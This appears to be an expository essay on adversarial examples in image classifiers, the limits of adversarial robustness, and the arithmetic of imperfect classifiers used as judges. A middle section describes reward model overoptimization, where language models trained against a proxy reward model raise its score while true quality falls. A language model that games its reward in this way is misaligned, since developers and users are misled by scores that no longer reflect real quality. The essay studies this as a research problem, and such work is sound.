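Several researchers published replies in the online journal Distill. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of features people do use. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy on the randomly labelled set. They explain the last row of the table less convincingly, because there a faint trace of a frog would have to affect the network's answer more than a clearly visible dog.

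In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on normal images. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from errors. Mistakes can carry information because a dog that a network labels as a cat probably has something in common with cats. The second network may therefore be picking up what the first one learned, but this must still include features that work on normal photographs.

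The most direct challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Ordinary adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. In Nakkiran's test, a newly trained network gave the intended wrong class for 52.1% of them. He then built a different set that fooled the original network almost as reliably but fooled a new one only 0.8% of the time. A network trained on this set reached only 2.5% accuracy on normal images, while one trained on ordinary adversarial examples under the same perturbation limit reached 23.7%. He also showed that a network trained to distinguish all-black from all-white images, with some noise and 10% wrong labels, becomes easy to fool even though a simple robust rule exists.

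Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their view, because the examples that did not fool other networks were the ones that taught a new network nothing useful. This seems right. Networks use real regularities that people don't notice, but they also have accidental weaknesses.

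The features may be less general than the word "real" suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features helped networks trained with labels but were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The features may also be less foreign to people. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them.

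Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed a different mechanism, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The overlaps do little harm on normal images, where few features are active at once, but many small changes to overlapping features can add up to a large change in one of them. More superposition made small artificial networks easier to fool, and training them to resist altered images reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real network, they could test only the effect of such training, because nobody has a way to control superposition in a real network.

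The two explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that networks trained to resist altered images drop their non-robust features, so they have fewer features to represent and need less overlap between them. On artificial data with known features, the networks dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

These features differ from a shortcut such as a marker on an X-ray, which is useless at another hospital. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on normal images from the same source as the training data, so their experiment doesn't show how well the features work elsewhere. It does show that a network can classify a normal image correctly for reasons a person looking at the image would never find.

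### The limit for people

Adding altered images during training, known as adversarial training, has raised robust accuracy considerably. The 2020 figures below come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the best ordinary classifiers with 186 robust models, 98 of which were tested on CIFAR-10 with the eight-step limit. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

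| | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on the 2020 leaderboard | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Most robust model, late 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| Best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison | 99.50 | not given |

The most robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier (6.4% versus 0.5%). Some of that difference comes from network design. The average gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.0 points to 7.6 when Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. His comparison includes no models newer than 2024, so the 75.28% may not be the best achievable today.

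In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data to see how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They fitted curves to the results and predicted that it would level off near 90%. Reaching 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

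To see whether people do better, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. If people got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images that fooled the network to be invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, an alteration meant to be invisible had made a horse look like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

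The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted limit is less impressive than it looks. Three people are a small sample, and they never saw the images they were assumed to get right. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images but still got around 11% wrong, so some of their mistakes were not due to the alterations. Most importantly, the search programs looked for images that fool the network, not people. A search aimed at people might find more of their errors, so 90% is not a human robust accuracy. Still, the invalid images show that even here, part of the remaining gap is a fault of the test.

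### A judge that is right 97% of the time

Developers also use classifiers to choose among outputs, such as answers written by a language model or designs for a part. Suppose 5% of 10,000 candidates are good, and a classifier correctly accepts 97% of the good ones and correctly rejects 97% of the bad ones. It accepts 485 of the 500 good candidates and 285 of the 9,500 bad ones, so 37% of the 770 it accepts are bad.

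In general, if a share g of the candidates is good and the judge has the same error rate e on both kinds, the share of bad ones among those it accepts is

(1 − g)e / ((1 − g)e + g(1 − e)).

| Good candidates | Bad share of accepted, judge right 97% | Bad share of accepted, judge right 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 5% | 37% | 16% |
| 1% | 75% | 50% |

The first judge is nearly perfect when tested on equal numbers of good and bad candidates. But when good candidates are rare, even a small rate of accepting bad ones means that bad candidates make up a large share of what gets through.

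Requiring a second, equally accurate judge to approve each item would reduce the share of accepted items that are bad from 37% to 1.8% if the two judges' errors were independent, but only to about 30% if the errors had a κ of 0.7.

Keeping only the highest-rated candidate is even riskier. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a judge scores 99.9% of candidates correctly. The other 0.1% are worthless, but the judge gives them the highest score.

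| Candidates to choose from | Chance that a worthless one wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 90 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 |

More candidates improve the choice at first, but beyond a certain number they make it worse, because the search becomes likely to include one of the rare candidates the judge gets wrong. The judge is still right on 99.9% of random candidates.

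### Training against the judge

Training a system to produce whatever the judge accepts creates a further problem. In the 5% example, suppose training makes accepted outputs more common but keeps their relative frequencies the same. Eventually the judge accepts everything the system produces, but 37% of it is still bad. The judge's accuracy falls from 97% on the original outputs to 63% on the new ones. The result is worse if the bad outputs that the judge accepts are easier to learn than the good ones.

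Language model developers face this problem with reward models. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and developers then train a language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues studied the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, because the study would have needed a huge number of human judgements. The gold model labelled the data for training other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then either selected language model outputs that scored well with a proxy or trained the language model to produce them, and checked the results with the gold model.

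The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept improving. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. It happened both when they picked the best of n outputs and when they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The gain is gone at log d = α/β, when d is e, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak. By then, the training has achieved nothing by the gold model's standard, even if the proxy score is at its highest.

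Because the gold model is not a person, these experiments can't show where the peak would be for human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's comparisons as the standard. The same curve fitted well, though one other simple curve fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of human-style comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, so a developer can't use their results to predict how much more data would postpone the decline.

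*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which a more accurate reward model did not necessarily lead to a stronger language model. The paper defines accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks correctly. This measure depends only on the order of the two scores in each pair, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give the outputs nearly equal scores, which would provide little guidance for training. Accuracy is also measured on a fixed set of pairs, while training produces new outputs.

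*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested how a reward model's accuracy affects the language models trained with it. Low scores on its benchmark roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality. Mismatches between the reward model and the language model mattered more. Results dropped significantly when the two started from different base models or had learned from different kinds of prompts, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Developers may therefore gain more from testing a reward model on outputs from the system it will train than from raising its accuracy by a few points.

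### When rare errors are cheap

In many uses, nobody searches for a classifier's errors. Someone who sorts holiday photographs has no reason to alter them, and a wrong label wastes only a few seconds. A robust classifier could be the worse choice for such a user. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fails on every adversarial image, as the ordinary network in the table did, and the most robust one fails on 24.7% of them. On unaltered images, the ordinary classifier has an error rate of 0.5% and the robust one 6.4%, so the ordinary classifier makes fewer errors overall unless more than about 7% of inputs are adversarial.

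Even the judge whose accepted candidates are 37% bad may be very useful. It reduces 10,000 candidates to 770 and loses only 15 of the 500 good ones. A person who then checks the 770 does about 8% of the work of checking all 10,000, and the judge's 285 wrong acceptances do little harm beyond the time it takes to reject them.

This argument is strong where its assumptions hold, as they probably do for most everyday classification. But the 7% figure weights all errors equally. Someone who deliberately gets a forged document past a classifier will choose one that is worth the effort, so a single success could do more harm than thousands of random mistakes. A developer who trains a system against a judge also can't assume that inputs are unselected, because training selects them. And if the system uses 10,000 accepted outputs before anyone looks at them, it is too late to check them easily.

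### Declining to answer

A person can check only the doubtful outputs instead of all of them. Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, usually a probability for the chosen class. With abstention, the classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person.

Suppose a classifier makes 30 errors on 1,000 images, and 20 of those errors are among the 100 images with the lowest confidence. If a person labels those 100 instead, the classifier makes ten errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls from 3% to 1.1%. The person should also make few errors if the images are just hard to see, since people in Mayo and colleagues' laboratory test made almost none when they had ten seconds per image.

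If the classifier is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, the 100 images will contain only about three errors. The other 27 remain among the 900, so the error rate there is still 3% and the person's work has achieved very little. Abstention therefore helps only to the extent that low confidence predicts error, and a developer can measure this only on inputs like those the classifier will receive in use.

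A search can find images that a network classifies wrongly with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise to people. The set of such images extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural pictures of a class, so the network confidently assigns vastly more images to a class than people would. A rule to abstain below 90% confidence would let all of these images through. It would also reject many correct answers from robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on normal images they classify correctly.

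The researchers searched for these noise images, so the images don't show that confident errors are common on ordinary photographs. But a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring output can also select confident errors. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the worthless ones are selected because the judge gives them its highest score, so discarding low-scoring outputs removes none of them. Checking a random sample of accepted outputs, whatever their score, is a better way to find the problem. If 37% of accepted outputs are bad, a person who checks 20 of them will find about seven.
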